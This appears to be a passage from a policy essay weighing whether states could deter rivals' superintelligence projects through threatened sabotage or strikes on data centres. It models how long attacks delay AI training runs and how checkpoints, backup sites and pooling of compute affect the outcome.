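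Experts disagree about how much an AI lead could weaken nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, which would make a disarming first strike realistic. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists reasons for doubt, including that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks and would probably still have dozens of warheads after an attack. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the race has a finish line, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

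The fear also depends on how suddenly AI improves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers two cases, which SLDinfo summarises in a piece of the same title (2026). If AI brings gradual benefits, a country that is somewhat behind would lose more from a war than from staying behind. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, it has to strike while it still can or accept permanent inferiority.

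The next premise is that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to defend. Frontier training needs billions of dollars of hardware at very large sites, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most developers as remarkably lax. Better protection would take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on the AI itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a government expecting sabotage will hold back or negotiate. Its rival threatens to stop the project in advance, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this preemptive action to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

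The idea has reached policy debates in Washington. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The report, which is not government policy, urges the United States to start preparing for such a confrontation with China.

Delaney puts numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

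- There is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will act and delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the result would fall to 15% if each were ten points lower or rise to 39% if each were ten points higher.

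### How long the delay has to be

The argument also needs a premise about how long sabotage delays a project, as Delaney's six-month figure illustrates. A project that recovers within a week has little reason to hold back.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat of attack would deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that halts its own project loses essentially the same thing as the victim of an attack, its programme. On the figures calculated so far, a state would often lose more by halting than by being attacked, because a developer that moves the reference run to a second site loses 37 days rather than the whole project.

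Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because it can steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend resources on protection. How strong this reply is depends on the cost of that protection. A second site is expensive, but an off-site checkpoint costs very little and saves 120 days in the reference case.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, helps to show why the length of the delay matters to the attacker as well. It gives the smallest prize for which a nuclear first strike would pay:

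**V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π**

Here *π* is the probability that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* is the cost of striking. The formula also applies to sabotage if *π* is the probability that the delay is long enough to matter. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth about 26 when *π* is 80%, but 910 when *π* is 10%.

Even these thresholds are too low for sabotage. A successful nuclear first strike removes the victim's means of retaliation, but losing a data centre leaves the victim's army and missiles intact. If the attacker has to expect the damage *D* whether or not the sabotage works, the threshold becomes (*I* + *D*) / *π*, which is 126 instead of 26 when *π* is 80%.

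Harris and Harris are more confident that sabotage can be decisive. They argue that even a cheap attack could settle a race to superintelligence, given their estimate that a site might need six months to a year to recover. The claim needs three conditions:

- The project depends on very few sites, so it has nowhere to move.
- The repair really takes that long.
- A rival is close enough behind to overtake during the delay.

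The last condition is the easiest to meet. Asia Society puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Harris and Harris consider it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American developer, and stolen models or methods would help a rival stay close. But if the rival were 90 days behind, the 37-day setback would still leave the project 53 days ahead. The rival would probably overtake it only if repairs took a long time and there was no good alternative site, or if no checkpoint survived.

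A recursion would increase the progress made in each of these weeks, as a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out. If research ran ten times as fast, 37 days would bring as much progress as a year does now. Even then, a 37-day setback would not be decisive, because the leader in the example would still start its recursion 53 days before the rival, enough time for almost a year and a half of progress at the current pace. An attack that shortens a lead without ending it may therefore leave the rival in nearly as much danger as before.

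### Knowing when to act

Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks several of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while an AI project can advance in steps so small that no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion as a red line, and argue that a vaguer threat can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the limit by bringing down the power grid. This example is only moderately persuasive, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, and outsiders may not notice a recursion, unlike a national blackout, which everyone can recognise.

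Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could reliably judge a rival's progress towards superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better methods are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American counterparts. A state may therefore mistake chips stockpiled for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause, or it may miss a real breakthrough until it is too late. Arnold adds that each side could strike early because it expects the other to do so.

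Governments may also be badly prepared to watch each other. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will conceal its strengths and weaknesses. According to the Chinese-language site 华侨网, Stokes concedes that for decades the US government has not been organised to obtain technical secrets by espionage.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but attribute that risk to the race itself rather than to MAIM. They want states to add inspections and other forms of verification over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says stability depends on each side having enough visibility and ability to sabotage, and suggests that states could increase both. Verification would help, but rivals are most likely to need it before they agree to it.

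A saboteur may have little time to react. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that a recursion could be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it takes months or years in most projections. Even with months available, a saboteur who waits for better evidence causes a shorter delay. With an off-site checkpoint, an incident on day 30 of the reference run delays it by 67 days, but one on day 80 delays it by only 17.

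### Attribution, retaliation and repeated attacks

A government may never learn who was behind a covert attack, whereas it usually knows who has fired a missile at it. Wildeford and Delaney see this as another weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because sabotage stops the project no matter who did it, and the prospect of being stopped is the deterrent.

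The reply works for a single act of sabotage but fits badly with their recommendation of a series of escalating interventions to communicate growing discomfort to a rival that races regardless. If the victim takes an outage for a failed pump, it won't know that anyone objected. Mistaking an accident for sabotage is more dangerous. Accidental failures at data centres are common, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival for one of them and retaliate.

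Fear of retaliation may also stop the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that a possible American superintelligence was a smaller risk than retaliation. Discussing Stokes's proposal, the arms analyst William Hartung similarly warned that a strike on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers.

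Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the rival's bid for total dominance came first. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but until they do, covert sabotage is more likely than open strikes. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour.

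A saboteur could try to make up for short delays by attacking repeatedly. If each attack stopped the run for 13 hours without causing damage, it would take more than 330 attacks to delay the run by six months, and a campaign that long could hardly stay covert. Longer outages add up faster, but the victim adapts. If the reference run relocated and then lost its second site too, the total setback would rise only from 37 days to 44, provided a third site of the same speed was available.

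Security would also improve after the first incident. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that projects of this importance will become much better protected, physically and against intrusion. Covert sabotage might then stop working, and a state that still wanted to stop its rival would have to attack openly. A deterrent that works only through open attack is less stable because each attack risks a war.

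### What very large strikes would achieve

Most of this debate took place without any estimate of the delay. In 2026 a quantitative model of open military strikes, published on an online forum, supplied one for the destruction of computing capacity across a whole country. It has four main inputs:

- The target is the amount of "effective compute" needed for a given level of AI, such as superintelligence. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better methods.
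- A forecast of global computing capacity gives each country a share. China's is about 14% at first and falls to 9% by the time of the strike, on the assumption that the United States closes some of China's routes to foreign chips.
- A model of software progress estimates how much faster methods improve when researchers have more compute.
- The strike itself can destroy different shares of a country's compute, once or repeatedly, and the victim may or may not combine what survives.

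In the model, the delay is the difference between the dates at which the country reaches the target with and without the strike. The estimated delay for very large strikes is roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

A single round of strikes on existing compute does much less. Even destroying 50% to 90% of it has very little effect on the overall timeline, because the country adds more compute each year than the year before, and these additions soon exceed what it lost. The survivors can also keep doing research, and a strike can't undo what researchers have already learned.

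A simpler calculation shows how much this result depends on growth and investment. Suppose a country's capacity doubles every nine months, the growth rate assumed earlier for a single developer. New construction replaces a destroyed share *x* after 9 × log₂(1 + *x*) months. The next table applies this formula to a strike that destroys 90% of capacity, then varies what happens to construction.

| After the strike | Time to regain the old capacity | Behind schedule after three years |
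|---|---|---|
| Construction continues as planned | 8 months | 3 weeks |
| The country builds half as much as planned | 13 months | 10 months |
| The attacker also destroys 90% of everything new | 30 months | 30 months |

In the first row, the loss almost disappears. In the last row, capacity stays at a tenth of the planned level but grows at the planned rate, so the country remains two and a half years behind. These figures cover only capacity, but the last one is consistent with the model's limit of three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute provides a lead of one to two years, which suggests a somewhat shorter delay.

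The result depends on how fast capacity grows. If capacity doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, all the times in the middle column would double, and the sustained attack would cause a five-year delay. The estimate of a modest delay therefore holds only while the present construction boom continues.

The assumption about investment is weaker. In the model, the victim spends whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule, but an acknowledged risk is that investors and insurers might avoid sites that an enemy has already bombed. The second row shows the effect if construction falls by half. After three years the delay is ten months, nearly all of it due to the missing construction rather than the strike. A government could replace the private money, but it would have to do so quickly and for years.

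### Pooling what survives

In the model, the victim's government can also take 90% of the surviving compute, and of any compute built later, and give it to the leading project for research. After a large one-off attack, this reallocation nearly cancels the delay. After a weaker one, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

If the leading project has a tenth of the country's compute before the attack, pooling the surviving compute leaves it no worse off unless the strikes destroy more than 89% of the total. If it starts with a quarter, the threshold is 72%. The project also gains compute by no longer serving customers, which the model otherwise assumes takes up to 37% of its compute.

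The model probably overstates what a government could do in practice, because it has pooling take place in the same month as the attack. Moving even one training run is assumed to take a week, or a month if engineers have to adapt the software to different chips. Pooled machines would also be spread over many sites with slow connections between them, so they could run separate experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning much sooner than they could join one training run.

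SLDinfo points out that no established measure exists for "compute mobilization latency", the time a state needs to redirect its computing capacity. A government could measure its own latency by running an exercise. Redirecting the capacity would have a high economic cost in any case, because companies and public services would lose most of the computing they depend on.

Pooling also leaves the country more exposed to a single setback. Before the attack, a country with several strong developers can lose one and still have the others. Once the government has put nine-tenths of the compute under one project, a theft, a bad technical decision or a corrupted model affects nearly all of it.

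### One secret site or many

The strike model leaves out sabotage short of open attack and treats the deterrent effect of lesser threats as unknown. Past cyberattacks offer some guidance, since their effects have often been temporary and reversible, but few targeted anything like a training run. The setbacks already calculated are a better guide to the loss of a single site.

Sabotage can delay a state project much longer than the loss of capacity suggests. Suppose it disables a site that holds 5% of a country's AI compute. If the country's compute doubles every nine months, new construction elsewhere replaces the loss in 19 days. But a secret project that is allowed to train only at that site can't use the new machines, and may still be waiting for repairs half a year later.

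| What the project can do after losing a site | Setback if a checkpoint survives | Setback if every copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two months for repairs to its only site | 60 days | 120 days |
| Wait six months for repairs to its only site | 180 days | 240 days |
| Move within a week to a second site half as fast | 37 days | 157 days |
| Move within a week to a second site just as fast | 7 days | 67 days |
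| Continue on three of four equal sites | 10 days | unlikely, if each site holds a full copy |

Against a rival two to three months behind, the single-site project loses most or all of its lead if repairs take two months, and all of it if they take six. A project with a second site at least half as fast as the first keeps part of its lead if a checkpoint survives, but little or none if every copy is lost. The run on four sites keeps most of its lead in every case. Unless the project has also lost its checkpoints, only the single site with a six-month repair comes close to Delaney's test of a six-month delay.

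The project may have saved the surviving checkpoint at the last moment. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a related plan, in which states destroy the compute of any country that breaks an agreement on AI. If those states take several days to detect the violation, the country could copy its model and research results out of the data centre before the attack and start well ahead in the race to rebuild.

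A dispersed national effort has another protection, which the table doesn't show. If several developers in a country work independently, a delay at the leading one sets the country back by the length of the delay or by its lead over the next developer, whichever is smaller. In mid-November 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, so a long outage at either company would hardly have changed the position of the United States at that moment. But it would have left the country with one leading developer instead of two, and more exposed to the next incident.

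Governments have reasons to concentrate AI development. CSIS expects China to put its limited compute into clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more, so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match American developers. In the United States, Harris and Harris describe growing calls for a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, including a formal recommendation from a congressional commission. A central project is easier to guard against spies and can train larger models, but it may put most of a country's progress in one or two places, where sabotage could set back more of it.

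*Against racing to AGI* argues that better methods, better chips and training across many locations will eventually remove the need for very large data centres. If so, sabotaging any one site would delay the project only briefly, and rivals would find it much harder to monitor.

Whether a government should make its project harder to delay depends on whether it wants MAIM to work. Delaney's list of measures that would support MAIM includes building data centres in remote places and leaving cyber defences below the highest level. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

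Several RAND researchers recommend resilience instead of threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also proposes mutual restraint. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis regardless of who reaches advanced AI first. A state that can absorb an attack has less reason to panic, and its rivals have less to gain from attacking it.

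The two approaches conflict more over spare sites than over checkpoints. Rivals would probably never notice an encrypted copy of a checkpoint in a vault, and it would not help a project train faster. But a spare site with 50,000 accelerators is visible from space, and a nervous rival could easily interpret it as preparation to race.
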